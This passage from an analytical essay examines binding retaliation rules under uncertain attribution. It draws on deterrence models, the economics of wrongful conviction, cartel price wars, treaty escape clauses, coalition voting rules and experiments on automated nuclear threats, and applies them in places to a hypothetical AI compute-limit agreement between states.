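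The suspect therefore attacks at half of its opportunities, or in a quarter of all periods. The paper gives the attack probability under the rule as 1/4, but it defines attack probabilities per opportunity, and by that definition the value would be 1/2. 1/4 is the correct rate per period, which is how the paper uses it when calculating the defender's beliefs.

A third policy would be to punish every middle or strong signal. The table compares all three.

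| | Discretion | Best rule | Punish every middle or strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks over 96 periods | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| Punishments of a guilty suspect | 20 | 9 | 20 |
| Punishments of an innocent suspect | 12 | 9 | 36 |
| Periods with wrongful retaliation | 12.5% | 9.4% | 37.5% |
| Share of punishments that are wrongful | 37.5% | 50% | 64% |
| Defender's average payoff per period | −0.425 | −0.256 | −0.392 |

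Under discretion, the defender loses an average of 0.5 per period to attacks and recovers 0.075 by punishing. Under the best rule, it loses 0.25 to attacks and about 0.006 to punishing. Punishing everything prevents no more attacks than the best rule does, but the defender loses about 0.142 per period to punishing. The suspect's average payoff also rises, from about −0.02 under discretion to 0.06 under the best rule, because the suspect gives up only its less valuable attacks and the defender punishes it much less often.

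Under the best rule, fewer innocent suspects are punished than under discretion, but they make up half of those punished, up from 37.5%. Their share rises because the rule prevents attacks that would otherwise have led to correct punishments. Someone who looked only at this share might conclude that the rule had made things worse.

A defender should also base its trigger on the evidence itself rather than on the suspect's probability of guilt. Suppose the rule required punishment whenever the suspect was at least 75% likely to be guilty. A strong signal meets that standard under discretion. Once the rule starts to deter attacks, the same signal means only a 50% chance of guilt, so the defender would stop punishing and the attacks would return. A trigger based on the signal avoids this problem because a strong signal is three times as likely after an attack as without one, however often the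 suspect attacks.

The paper's Proposition 7 extends the preference for strong evidence to games with several suspects. It compares two signals that are informative about the same suspect and no other. If the best rule punishes more than discretion does after the weaker signal, it also punishes more after the stronger one. If it punishes less after the stronger signal, it also punishes less after the weaker one. Commitment therefore favours punishing strong evidence, but the result does not rank signals that point to different suspects.

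### What courts can teach about wrongful punishment

Economists have studied the same problem in criminal law. In a 1986 paper, Ivan Png modelled a person deciding whether to commit a crime when courts make two kinds of mistake. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, write his result as the condition that the person obeys the law only if the gain from crime is less than *f*(1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂), where *f* is the penalty, *e*₁ is the chance of punishing an innocent person and *e*₂ is the chance of acquitting a guilty one.

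The two mistakes therefore weaken deterrence equally, which is why punishing on the middle signal does not help. Compared with never punishing on it, always doing so raises the chance of punishing an innocent suspect by a third and lowers the chance of missing a guilty one by a third, so the two changes cancel out. Rizzolli and Stanca add that if people are risk-averse, punishing the innocent does more damage than acquitting the guilty, because an innocent person has no proceeds of crime to soften the penalty. It is unclear whether governments behave this way.

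Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, argues that some wrongful convictions don't weaken deterrence. Someone who decides not to commit a murder need not fear being wrongly convicted of it, because there will be no body. They could still be convicted of someone else's murder, but committing a murder themselves would not remove that risk. Lando therefore separates mistakes about who committed a crime (misidentification) from mistakes about whether a crime took place (false alarms).

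The model of Baliga and colleagues has the same feature. Under the Iranian rule above, Iran punishes Saudi Arabia for eight Israeli attacks in every 90 periods. These punishments don't make Saudi Arabia more willing to attack, because it could not have prevented them by holding back. But Israel escapes punishment for all eight attacks, which weakens deterrence. *How does the probability of convicting the wrong person affect the standard* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2016) makes the corresponding point about courts, where convicting the wrong person can also mean letting the real offender go.

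In *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012) reply to Lando that wrongful convictions generally do weaken deterrence. The disagreement matters less for a defender's rule than it might seem, because a defender has reason to avoid both false alarms, which reduce the reward for good behaviour, and misidentifications, which do harm mainly by letting the guilty escape.

Kaplow (2011), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, treats the amount of proof required as a policy choice that should balance deterrence against the "chilling" of desirable behaviour. Chilling happens when people avoid useful activities because they might be punished by mistake. In the chip example, an innocent company might decide not to build a large weather-simulation centre because it would look suspicious. Baliga and colleagues' model leaves out this effect because its suspects can only attack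 or refrain. Including it would make weak evidence an even worse reason to punish.

Wrongful punishment can also make blame less informative. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, points out that frequent wrongful convictions have this effect on criminal records. The best rule in the three-signal example could have a similar effect, because half of those it punishes are innocent. If part of the penalty is damage to a state's reputation, other states may learn to discount the blame, and the rule would deter less than calculated.

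### Holding governments responsible for their territory

In a 2010 book on cyberwar, Richard Clarke and Robert Knake proposed holding governments responsible for any cyberattack that comes from their territory, whether or not they approved it. Like Kennedy's pledge about missiles from Cuba, the rule spares the defender from proving who gave the order.

Baliga and colleagues agree that more aggressive retaliation would deter more attacks, but they object to retaliating on evidence as weak as a server's location. An attacker can route an attack through another country, so the location may reveal little about who is responsible. A rule based on the last visible server would have meant blaming the United Arab Emirates for Solar Sunrise.

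A government that expects punishment for attacks from its territory has a reason to police its own networks, and some governments could probably stop many of these attacks. This is a possible defence of the proposal, but their model cannot test it because no suspect in the model can prevent another's attack. The proposal looks strongest where governments can see and control what happens on their territory. They may be better able to do this with a large data centre than with a hacked computer, since a data centre is hard to hide from the local authorities and needs a great deal of electricity.

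In their policy essay, Baliga and colleagues recommend committing to retaliate more aggressively after clearly attributable attacks and less aggressively after especially ambiguous ones. Baliga told Kellogg Insight that "when there's a lot of noise, you might actually want to back off."

Punishing after strong signals takes more commitment than holding back after weaker ones. In the three-signal example, once the rule is working, a middle signal means only a 25% chance of guilt. Even a defender who gains 3/5 from punishing would need a 40% chance, so it would not want to punish. Defenders need the commitment only after strong signals, when one who gains 1/5 from punishing must sometimes do so at an expected loss of 0.3. In practice, though, a government facing public anger after a visible attack might want to punish somebody on weak evidence, and a binding promise of restraint could then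 be useful.

A mild response to ambiguous evidence can weaken deterrence. Baliga and colleagues show that a defender that gains access to a less destructive weapon may use that weapon when it would otherwise have used a stronger one, so attackers have less to fear. The defender may do better by committing never to use the weaker weapon.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The best rule requires the defender to know its error rates fairly well. In the three-signal example, suppose strong signals actually appeared in 25% of quiet periods instead of about 17%. Punishing three-quarters of strong signals would then raise an attacker's chance of punishment by less than 19 percentage points, and the suspect would go back to attacking at every opportunity. Even punishing every strong signal would only just deter the suspect when its gain from attacking was 1/4. A defender with few past cases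 might easily make an error this large.

The results also change if punishing the right culprit hurts the defender, as cutting off chip sales might. Suppose each correct punishment in the three-signal example lowered the defender's payoff by 0.2. With discretion, the defender would never punish, and its average payoff would be −0.5. A rule of punishing after three-quarters of strong signals would still be better, with an average payoff of about −0.38. But each punishment would now reduce its expected payoff by 0.7, so the defender would need a much stronger commitment to keep to the rule.

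The formal model's most serious omission is counter-retaliation, because its suspects never strike back. The policy essay opens with an imagined crisis in which Iran attacks the United States through a Chinese server using North Korean methods. The United States retaliates against China, China strikes back, and the crisis escalates to an American missile strike.

If innocent suspects in the three-signal example retaliate when punished, the harshest policy, which punishes every middle or strong signal, becomes worse than discretion once each wrongful punishment harms the defender by just 0.14 more. The best rule punishes fewer innocent suspects, so it remains better than discretion until the extra harm reaches about 2.6 times the harm of an attack. By then, a defender with discretion would never punish. If a cyber intrusion led to a missile exchange, the extra harm could plausibly exceed that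 limit.

Counter-retaliation might also be less common than this suggests. Baliga and colleagues speculate that a wrongly punished victim may not strike back if it cannot tell who struck it, so poor attribution could sometimes stop a conflict from spreading. That would not help a defender whose rule is public. The defender must announce which evidence it will punish if it is to deter anyone, and an innocent victim can tell from the announcement who punished it.

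## Models of softer rules: temporary punishment, costly overrides and votes

Under the rules examined so far, the defender must carry out every required punishment, including wrongful ones. Softer rules can end the punishment after a fixed time, let the defender break the rule if it accepts a penalty, or require several members of a coalition to agree before the coalition punishes anyone. Most of the theory on time limits and penalized exceptions comes from work on cartels, inflation and trade, and only part of it applies to retaliation.

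### Punishment for a fixed time

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm could earn more by secretly selling more than its share. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) studied a cartel whose members cannot see each other's output. They see only the market price, which falls both when a member cheats and when demand is weak, so a low price may be a false alarm.

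The firms agree on a trigger price and keep output low as long as the market price stays above it. If the price drops below the trigger, every firm returns to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, regardless of prices during that time, and then they all cooperate again.

No firm in the model ever cheats, and every firm can work out that the others have no reason to. When the price falls, they all know that weak demand caused it, but they start a price war anyway. Green and Porter explain that if firms did not respond to low prices, restraint would no longer be each firm's best choice. The defender in the North Korean example was in the same position once its rule worked.

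Unlike that defender, no member of the cartel is tempted to back down alone. Once the others are competing, a firm that keeps its own output low only loses sales, so each firm wants to join the price war. The threat is therefore credible without a law, pledge or delegated commander. But all the firms would gain by agreeing to skip a particular war, and the threat would weaken if they could easily do so. The model leaves out such negotiations.

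A price war hurts every firm, so the cartel does not have to work out who cheated. Members of an AI agreement could copy this by suspending their limit on training for six months whenever monitors found an unexplained large run. The threat would be believable, since few governments would want to keep to the limit alone. But the punishment would be the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, and the models trained during those months would still exist afterwards.

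All the members would also need to see the same signal. In Green and Porter's model the market price is public, so the firms start and stop fighting together. A coalition could not coordinate in this way using secret intelligence held by one government.

### How strict and how long

A cartel can react to weak evidence with short price wars or wait for strong evidence and fight longer ones. A simplified version of Green and Porter's condition shows the trade-off. Suppose the trigger fires with probability *a* each week when nobody cheats and *b* when one firm does, and a price war lasts *L* weeks. A week of cooperation is worth 1 more to a firm than a week of price war, and cheating for a week brings an extra *g*. If the firms care about later weeks as much as about this one, cheating does not pay as long as

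*g* ≤ (*b* − *a*) × *L* / (1 + *aL*)

The term *L*/(1 + *aL*) is a firm's loss from one price war. It is smaller than *L* because later false alarms would have interrupted cooperation in some of those weeks anyway. The firms cooperate in a fraction 1/(1 + *aL*) of weeks.

Green and Porter describe a hypothetical industry in which each week of cooperation has a 2.5% chance of triggering a ten-week price war. On average, the industry has one price war a year and cooperates 80% of the time, so each war costs a firm as much as it gains from eight weeks of cooperation. If a week of cheating brings extra profit equal to the gain from one week of cooperation, it has to raise the probability of a war by at least 12.5 percentage points, to 15%, for the threat to deter cheating.

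The table compares this trigger with two invented ones. In all three rows, prices are assumed to follow a bell curve, and cheating is assumed to lower the average price by the same amount.

| Trigger fires when nobody cheats | Trigger fires when one firm cheats | Weeks of price war needed | Share of weeks with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 6.3 | 62% |
| 2.5% | 15% | 10 | 80% |
| 1% | 8% | 16.7 | 86% |

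With stricter triggers, the firms fight longer wars but spend less time at war overall. A price low enough to start a war is 3.6 times as likely when a firm has cheated as when none has under the loosest trigger, and eight times as likely under the strictest. In this example, the share of time spent cooperating depends only on that ratio. Requiring strong evidence is therefore better for temporary punishment too, as it was in the three-signal example.

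Long punishments deter only those who care about the distant future. If each week counted 10% less than the one before, no price war, however long, would deter cheating under the two stricter triggers, because most of the punishment would come too late to matter. The loosest trigger would still work with a 12-week war. It is unrealistic for a railway or a government to discount that steeply by the week, but a government that expects to lose the next election might do so by the year. An agreement with such a government may need to respond quickly to weaker evidence, which would lead to more wrongful punishment.

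### The railway cartel of 1880–1886

The Joint Executive Committee, a legal cartel of American railways, offers a partial test of this theory. It set rates for freight, mostly grain, from Chicago to the East Coast. Its manager, Albert Fink, announced the official rate and paid people to count the wagons leaving Chicago. The railways therefore knew how much each of them carried, but not whether a rival had secretly offered a customer a discount.

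Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data to test whether the railways had switched between cooperation and competition, or whether changes in demand and costs alone could explain the rates. He rejected the second explanation. In a 2022 lecture at MIT, the economist Glenn Ellison said that rates in the data averaged about 28 cents per 100 pounds in cooperative weeks and 16 cents during price wars. In one case, he noted, the rate fell from 35 cents to 16 within a week, which no plausible change in costs could have caused.

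The exact timing of the wars is harder to establish. Price wars took up 82 of the 328 weeks by Porter's estimates, but 125 by reports from the time, according to figures in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013).

A cartel that kept collapsing and starting again would produce a similar pattern, so switching alone does not show that the railways followed Green and Porter's scheme. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, therefore examined what happened just before the price wars. If the theory is right, the wars should follow weeks in which a railway appeared to have cheated. The railways could count wagons but could not see discounts, so the sign of possible cheating was a surge in traffic instead of a fall in price.

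He found "some support" for the theory. The price wars came in long, unbroken stretches. The estimates in his lecture imply that cooperation had about a 97% chance of surviving another week, and that a war had about a 7% chance of ending each week. Wars were somewhat more likely to start after unusually high total demand or an unusually large share for one railway, though the statistical evidence for this was marginal.

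As measured, these triggers were too weak to deter cheating. Ellison said that a railway could gain perhaps 10% in market share by cheating, while raising the probability of a price war by only a few percentage points. Fink may have been too slow to start wars, in which case the railways had good reason to cheat, and Ellison found suggestive evidence that they did. Alternatively, Fink may have used a sharper trigger that the surviving data capture only roughly. With only eight to eleven wars in the record, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

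Mariuzzo and Walsh later added data on grain prices and found that unexpected price changes in New York, not unusual market shares, set off the unstable periods. If they are right, the railways repeatedly punished each other for shocks that none of them had caused, much as the model predicts. The record is good evidence that cooperation can recover from repeated punishment, but weaker evidence that the punishment prevented cheating.

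### Treaties that tolerate some violation

Governments sometimes break a promise because of domestic pressure they did not foresee. Knowing this, they may avoid threatening each other with long punishments. Downs and Rocke use this in *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995) to explain why states sign treaties that demand less than they could. According to the summary in Rosendorff and Milner's *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), uncertainty about domestic politics leads governments to choose shorter punishments, which support less cooperation.

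In the cartel formula, for example, a trigger probability of 2.5% and a ten-week price war would let the firms resist a temptation worth 1. If they cut the war to five weeks, they would cooperate 89% of the time instead of 80%, but they could resist a temptation of only about 0.56. They would then have to agree on something less tempting to break, such as a smaller cut in output.

Asking for a little less may also sacrifice little. Green and Porter note that a cartel does best by giving up some profit in normal times so that price wars are rarer and shorter. Near the most profitable price, a small price cut barely reduces the firms' profits, yet it makes cheating less attractive. Something similar could be true of a limit on computing power. If a slightly higher limit removed most of the temptation to exceed it, the members could deter violations with milder penalties and harm fewer innocent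 parties.

### Breaking a rule at a known price

In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann modelled a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This keeps inflation low on average, but in a deep recession the banker does too little to support output. In her model the government can still override the banker by dismissing them, but doing so harms the government. After ordinary shocks, the government accepts the banker's policy because an override would do it more harm than good. After an extreme shock, the banker foresees that the government would accept that harm, and changes policy enough to avoid dismissal.

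The override can therefore shape policy even if no one uses it. A general bound by a retaliation doctrine might likewise moderate a response if political leaders could overrule the doctrine with painful but bearable consequences. An observer who saw no overrides might wrongly conclude that the power to override made no difference.

This works because breaking the rule carries a penalty, and governments set that penalty partly by choosing how strongly to commit. In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) point out that breaking a stronger commitment carries a larger penalty, which is a key reason policymakers hold back from making one.

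Rosendorff and Milner model a trade agreement in which two governments promise each other low trade barriers but face unpredictable pressure from their own industries. A government under heavy pressure can protect an industry for a while if it openly accepts a penalty, such as lowering another barrier. It then returns to the agreement, and the other side does not retaliate.

An invented example shows why the size of the penalty matters. Suppose breaking the agreement for a year is worth 1 to a government in a normal year and 10 in a crisis, and future cooperation is worth 6. If the penalty is 3, the government complies in normal years, and in a crisis it breaks the agreement, accepts the penalty and remains a member. If the penalty is 0.5, it breaks the agreement every year. If the penalty is 8, it leaves the agreement in a crisis, because the penalty is greater than the value of all future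 cooperation.

The two governments don't need an outside authority to enforce the penalty, since one that refuses to accept it can expect retaliation. An institution only has to confirm that the penalty was real. An escape clause might also make attribution easier in an AI agreement, though this is speculative. If a state with an urgent reason to exceed the limit could declare the run and accept the penalty, a secret run would look more suspicious. Rosendorff and Milner note that some arms control agreements, including the Strategic Arms Limitation agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, had no such clause.

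### Freedom up to a limit

Another way to soften a rule is to allow free choice within a fixed range. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) consider a person deciding how much freedom to leave to their future self. The future self will know more, for example how urgent this year's expenses are, but will also be tempted to spend too much. No outsider can verify the urgency, so the person can't write it into a contract, and any freedom to meet real needs is also freedom to give in to temptation.

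Under fairly broad conditions, the best rule is to set a minimum level of saving and allow freedom above it. Suppose the need for money now is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, and temptation makes the future self give later consumption only 80% of its proper weight. A future self with a need of 1.3 then spends like an untempted person with a need of 1.3/0.8, or about 1.6. No real need is that high, so only temptation can explain such spending, and there is no reason to allow it.

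The best limit in this example is even stricter. The formula of Amador and colleagues caps spending at what a future self with a need of 1.0 would choose, so half of all future selves hit the cap. It keeps some of them from meeting real needs, but the person accepts this because it also prevents a good deal of overspending.

A limit like this works without a penalty for crossing it, but it is not always the best rule. *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, by Ambrus and Egorov, corrects two of the original paper's results and shows that the best rule can include money burning, the economists' term for a penalty that benefits nobody. A costly override may therefore be worth having even if nobody gains from the penalty for using it.

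Amador and colleagues also apply their results to governments that value public spending more than citizens do, for which the equivalent rule is a spending cap. Halac and Yared extend the analysis to shocks that persist over time, and observe that a fiscal constitution cannot prescribe a policy for every contingency. Similarly, the people who write a retaliation rule cannot foresee every kind of evidence.

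### What carries over to retaliation

A minimum or maximum punishment for a given kind of evidence is a defender's equivalent of a savings rule. A defender that tends to back down needs a minimum, with freedom to go further, while one that tends to lash out under public pressure needs a maximum. A defender may not know in advance which of these it will be tempted to do, whereas economists can usually assume that people save too little and governments spend too much.

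The savings model also suggests that a rule can cover evidence everyone can check, such as an undeclared shipment of chips, while discretion is most useful for secret evidence the rule cannot specify, such as a report from a spy inside the suspect's government.

The lesson about the size of the penalty for overriding the rule also applies here. Suppose that in the North Korean example, an international crisis in one period out of ten raises the defender's loss from a wrongful punishment from 1/2 to 3, because the suspect might start a war. The rule requires punishment after every signal, but the defender can skip a punishment by accepting a loss of 1, perhaps in reputation.

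The defender then punishes in ordinary periods and overrides the rule in crises. If the suspect cannot tell when the defender is in a crisis, attacking still raises its chance of punishment by 45 percentage points on average, enough to deter a suspect who gains 1/3 from attacking. Over 48 periods, the defender's average loss is 6.6, compared with 9 without the override. If the penalty for overriding were 0.4, the defender would override after every signal, making the rule worthless. It would never override if the penalty were above 3.

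Retaliation differs from economic policy in that the suspect can choose when to attack. Nobody times a recession to exploit a central bank's escape clause, but a suspect that recognises a crisis can attack when it expects the defender to override the rule. It will not attack in every crisis, because the defender would then be sure of its guilt and would punish it. In the stable outcome, the suspect attacks in about 31% of crisis periods, compared with 67% if overriding carried no penalty. The penalty therefore reduces attacks even though the defender sometimes overrides the rule and incurs it.

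A suspect that expects an override attacks more often, which makes it more likely to be guilty and gives the defender more reason to punish. Expectations have the opposite effect on a fixed exchange rate, because investors who expect the government to abandon it sell the currency, which makes the rate harder to defend. A retaliation rule with an override may therefore be less prone to sudden collapse than a currency peg, though the attacks that restore the defender's resolve do damage.

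A penalty for overriding the rule does little to separate innocent suspects from guilty ones. While the rule is working, the defender expects every suspect to be innocent, so it is about equally tempted to override whether or not a suspect can clear its name. With the penalty, the defender overrides only when punishment would be unusually harmful. If a defender wants to spare suspects who can prove their innocence, the rule should state what counts as proof and how long suspects have to produce it.

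Mistakes in retaliation may also be harder to undo than mistakes in monetary or trade policy. A central bank that reacts too strongly can reverse course, and a government can lower a tariff again. A defender can restore chip sales to a wrongly accused country, but it cannot take back a missile strike. Time limits and overrides are therefore better suited to sanctions than to force, and the waivers and snapback procedures that governments have used mostly concern sanctions.

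### Requiring several votes

A coalition can also soften its rule by requiring a vote. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, studies a coalition that jointly owns its means of retaliation, which no group of states does today. He treats the voting rule like a medical test, which should detect as many real cases as possible and raise few false alarms.

Each coalition member receives a signal and votes for or against retaliation. The coalition retaliates if enough members vote for it. The attacker knows the voting rule and holds back if the probability of retaliation is at least *B*/(*B* + *C*), where *B* is its gain if it escapes retaliation and *C* is its loss if the coalition retaliates.

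Suppose each member of a four-member coalition has an 80% chance of voting to punish after a real attack and a 10% chance when there was none. If the members' errors are independent, the number of votes required greatly affects how likely the coalition is to punish in either case.

| Votes required | Chance of punishing a real attack | Chance of punishing when there was no attack | Largest gain deterred, as a multiple of the loss |
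|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 34.4% | 624 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 5.2% | 36 |
| 3 | 81.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 41.0% | 0.01% | 0.7 |

If the coalition faced 50 harmless but suspicious incidents a year, a single-vote rule would lead to about 17 wrongful retaliations a year. A two-vote rule would lead to between two and three a year, and a three-vote rule to about one every five years. Under a unanimity rule, the coalition would almost never punish an innocent party, but it would also leave most real attacks unpunished.

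The two-vote rule is the strongest deterrent by Baliga and colleagues' measure, which takes the risk of punishment after attacking and subtracts the risk of punishment after holding back. The difference is 92 percentage points for the two-vote rule, 82 for the three-vote rule, 65 for the single-vote rule and 41 for unanimity. The single-vote rule looks strongest in the table only because Aambø's attacker ignores the risk of being punished if it holds back.

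But a coalition doesn't need the strongest possible deterrent. If a suspect's gain from attacking is a third of its loss from punishment, as in the North Korean example, a difference of 41 points is enough, so even a rule requiring unanimity would deter it. With good estimates of its members' reliability, a coalition could require the highest number of votes that still deters the suspects it worries about. Since those estimates will be uncertain, requiring three votes may be better than requiring four, because it leaves a much wider margin for error and increases wrongful retaliation only slightly.

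Aambø also compares seven ways of distributing voting power among four members, under 14 assumptions about how reliable each member is. He scores how well the weighted vote total separates real attacks from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Equal votes have the highest average score, 0.932. The average is 0.931 when members with better technology get slightly more weight, and 0.719 when one member decides alone.

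Unequal votes can do better than equal votes when the extra weight goes to the most reliable members. In one such case, weighting members by their distance from the attacker gave the best result. When the least reliable member decided alone, the score fell below 0.5. Equal votes are therefore a sensible choice for a coalition that does not know whose intelligence to trust.

Among the equal-vote rules, requiring two votes did best on average. Aambø calls this majority rule, although by his own definition a majority of four would be three. If we leave out one case in which the members were close to guessing, the two-vote rule on average punished 92% of real attacks and retaliated 12% of the time when there was no attack. His method for choosing the number of votes treats a missed attack and a wrongful retaliation as equally bad. A coalition with nuclear weapons would presumably not accept that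 rate of wrongful retaliation and would want to require more votes.

### When members share the same mistake

All these figures assume that members make their mistakes independently. Aambø acknowledges that this is very unlikely, since allies share intelligence and influence each other. His simulations do not test correlated mistakes, but the four-member example can be used to do so.

Suppose that half the time all four members rely on the same report and vote the same way. When they do, they punish a real attack 80% of the time and punish when there was no attack 10% of the time. The other half of the time they judge independently, as before. Under the three-vote rule, the chance of wrongful retaliation rises from 0.4% to 5.2%. Requiring unanimity lowers it only to 5.0%. If the members always relied on the same report, every voting rule would give the same result as one member deciding alone.

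A coalition that wants protection from false alarms should therefore develop separate sources of evidence before it adds votes. For an AI agreement, one member might analyse satellite images, another track chip sales and a third measure electricity use, with each recording its judgment before seeing the others'. Members could still make the same error, since a legal weather simulation would look suspicious in both the chip records and the electricity readings.

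Aambø also assumes that members vote according to their own signal and willingness to retaliate, without trying to manipulate the outcome. But some members may have other reasons to vote no, such as a close alliance with the suspect or a chip industry that depends on it. If one of the four always refuses, a unanimity rule deters nobody. The three-vote rule then needs all three remaining members to agree, and its chance of punishing a real attack falls from 82% to 51%. The two-vote rule still punishes 90% of real attacks, and wrongful retaliation falls to 2.8%.

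Changing the default would not alter these numbers if all four members voted, because punishing unless two object is the same as requiring three votes in favour. The default matters when members abstain or fail to vote in time. When the default is to punish, their silence counts for punishment instead of against it.

A vote can also bring back the problem a binding rule was meant to solve, because once deterrence works, members who vote on whether punishment is worthwhile will vote no. Aambø avoids this by fixing the probability of each vote in advance. A real coalition could come closer to his assumption by asking members only whether the evidence named in the rule has appeared, and punishing automatically if they say yes.

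## Experiments on automatic threats and on punishment under doubt

Much of the argument about binding rules depends on two predictions. The first is that suspects will find a threat easier to believe if punishment is automatic, because the defender can't back down when the evidence arrives. The second is that a defender with discretion will hold back when it doubts a suspect's guilt. Researchers have tested the first by asking people to imagine a nuclear crisis, and the second with games played for small sums of money.

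### Handing the threat to a machine

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that automation lets a leader commit more firmly than other methods. An officer authorized to launch nuclear weapons can still decide that doing so would be suicidal. A computer will launch whenever its conditions are met, unless its programmers made it weigh the consequences. But leaders must still build the system, switch it on and refrain from overriding it, so automation mostly moves the human decision earlier.

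During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for nuclear retaliation, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, and some form of it may still be active. Once someone had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working communications link to the Soviet leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, on the presumption that the leaders were dead.

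This trigger was fairly resistant to false alarms because it required an explosion as well as the loss of contact. It would not have responded to the false warning of an American strike that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to report in 1983, since nothing had exploded. But the sensors could not identify who had fired a missile. The official in the bunker could also have refused to launch, so Dead Hand was closer to delegation than to a fully automatic response.

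Some American scholars want the United States to build a similar system because newer weapons such as hypersonic missiles would leave leaders very little time to respond to an attack. Critics reply that automatic systems can fail and that operators may trust them too much. A third party could also hack such a system to start a war between two of its enemies.

### A nuclear threat with and without a human decision

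Schwartz and Horowitz asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030, with Vladimir Putin still in power. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automatic version they also confirm that the system is on.

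Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, and said whether Britain should help cross it. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use one by mistake even if NATO did not cross the line.

In the first two studies, each member of the public read only one version of the threat. The second study left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real automatic system might have an override. The third study used the second study's wording, but each Member of Parliament (MP) read both versions in random order.

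| Effect of automating the threat | Study 1: 800 UK citizens, 2023 | Study 2: about 1,060 UK citizens, 2024 | Study 3: 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

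In the first study, 20% of participants strongly opposed crossing the line when a computer controlled the launch, compared with 10.9% when Putin did. But between 42% and 47% supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz think this support reflects Britain's treaty commitment to defend Estonia and a suspicion that Russia was bluffing.

They theorize that automation makes people more willing to back down because it makes the threat more believable. Only the first study shows both effects. In the second, participants believed the automatic threat more but were not clearly more willing to back down. In the third, the MPs were more willing to back down but did not find the automatic threat more believable.

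Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automatic system, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer. The MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented automatic threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. The sample was small, so the result could also be due to chance. Each MP read both versions and could probably guess what the study was comparing, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that supports this kind of design.

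### Fear of accidents

The answers about accidents raise a problem for the theory. In Baliga and colleagues' model, a suspect is deterred by how much attacking would raise its chance of punishment. In the first study, automation added 12.3 points to the perceived chance of a nuclear strike if NATO crossed the line, and over 13 points to the perceived chance of a mistaken strike if it did not. The gap between the two did not grow, so by this measure the automatic threat should have deterred no better than the human one, yet it made participants more reluctant to cross the line.

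Participants may have expected that backing down would end the crisis, and the risk of an accident with it. Schwartz and Horowitz similarly say that fear of accidents might encourage the target to give in. Participants may also have reacted to how dangerous the situation seemed, without comparing the two risks. If suspects generally behave that way, false alarms will weaken a threat less than the models predict. But the survey questions were not designed for this subtraction, so the result is only suggestive.

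### Limits of the nuclear studies

In these studies, an aggressor makes the threat to keep territory it has just seized. A defender's threat might be more believable even without automation, in which case automating it would add less credibility. The scenario also leaves no doubt about who attacked, since NATO would know whether it had attacked and Russia would have no other suspect.

Participants also learned from trusted intelligence agencies that the system was on. In a real crisis, a government would have to judge whether the other side was lying about its system. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a leader could make the claim of having one more believable by demonstrating the system, announcing it publicly or describing it in private messages. They expect that even some chance that the system is real would add credibility, but they did not test this.

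A defender may be able to gain some credibility without a machine by making its threat explicit. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also reports on participants who read a vaguer threat that did not explicitly mention nuclear use. Participants found both explicit threats more believable than the vague one and were more willing to give in to them. This fits Schelling's advice to leave little room for interpretation.

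Explicit threats may also provoke the people they target. Compared with the vague threat, the automatic one made the British public see Russia as more threatening and increased support for military spending. Neither outcome clearly differed between the automatic threat and the explicit threat that Putin controlled.

### Punishing on unreliable evidence

The other prediction is that a defender with discretion will spare suspects who may well be innocent. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni tested this in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010). They recruited 192 people in Bonn to play a ten-round game in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so players earned the most individually by contributing nothing, even though the group earned the most when everyone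 contributed all their tokens.

In three versions of the game, players then saw a report of what each of the others had contributed and could pay to punish them. For every token a player spent on punishment, the target lost three. The reports were always correct in one version, correct 90% of the time in another and half the time in the third. An incorrect report showed a random number. In the third version, a player who contributed all 20 tokens therefore had a 25% chance of being shown to another player as having contributed fewer than ten. A fourth version also had reports that were correct half the time, but no punishment.

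Players punished more often as the reports became less reliable, although the researchers had expected them to punish less. They punished 12.8% of the time when reports were always correct, 17.5% when reports were 90% correct and 25.2% when half were wrong. The average punishment fell slightly, from 2.2 tokens to 1.8. Only the differences between the most and least reliable versions were close to statistically significant.

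Some of this increase probably occurred because incorrect reports made generous players look selfish. Players made some allowance for unreliable reports by responding less strongly to each low one, but they also became more willing to punish small shortfalls.

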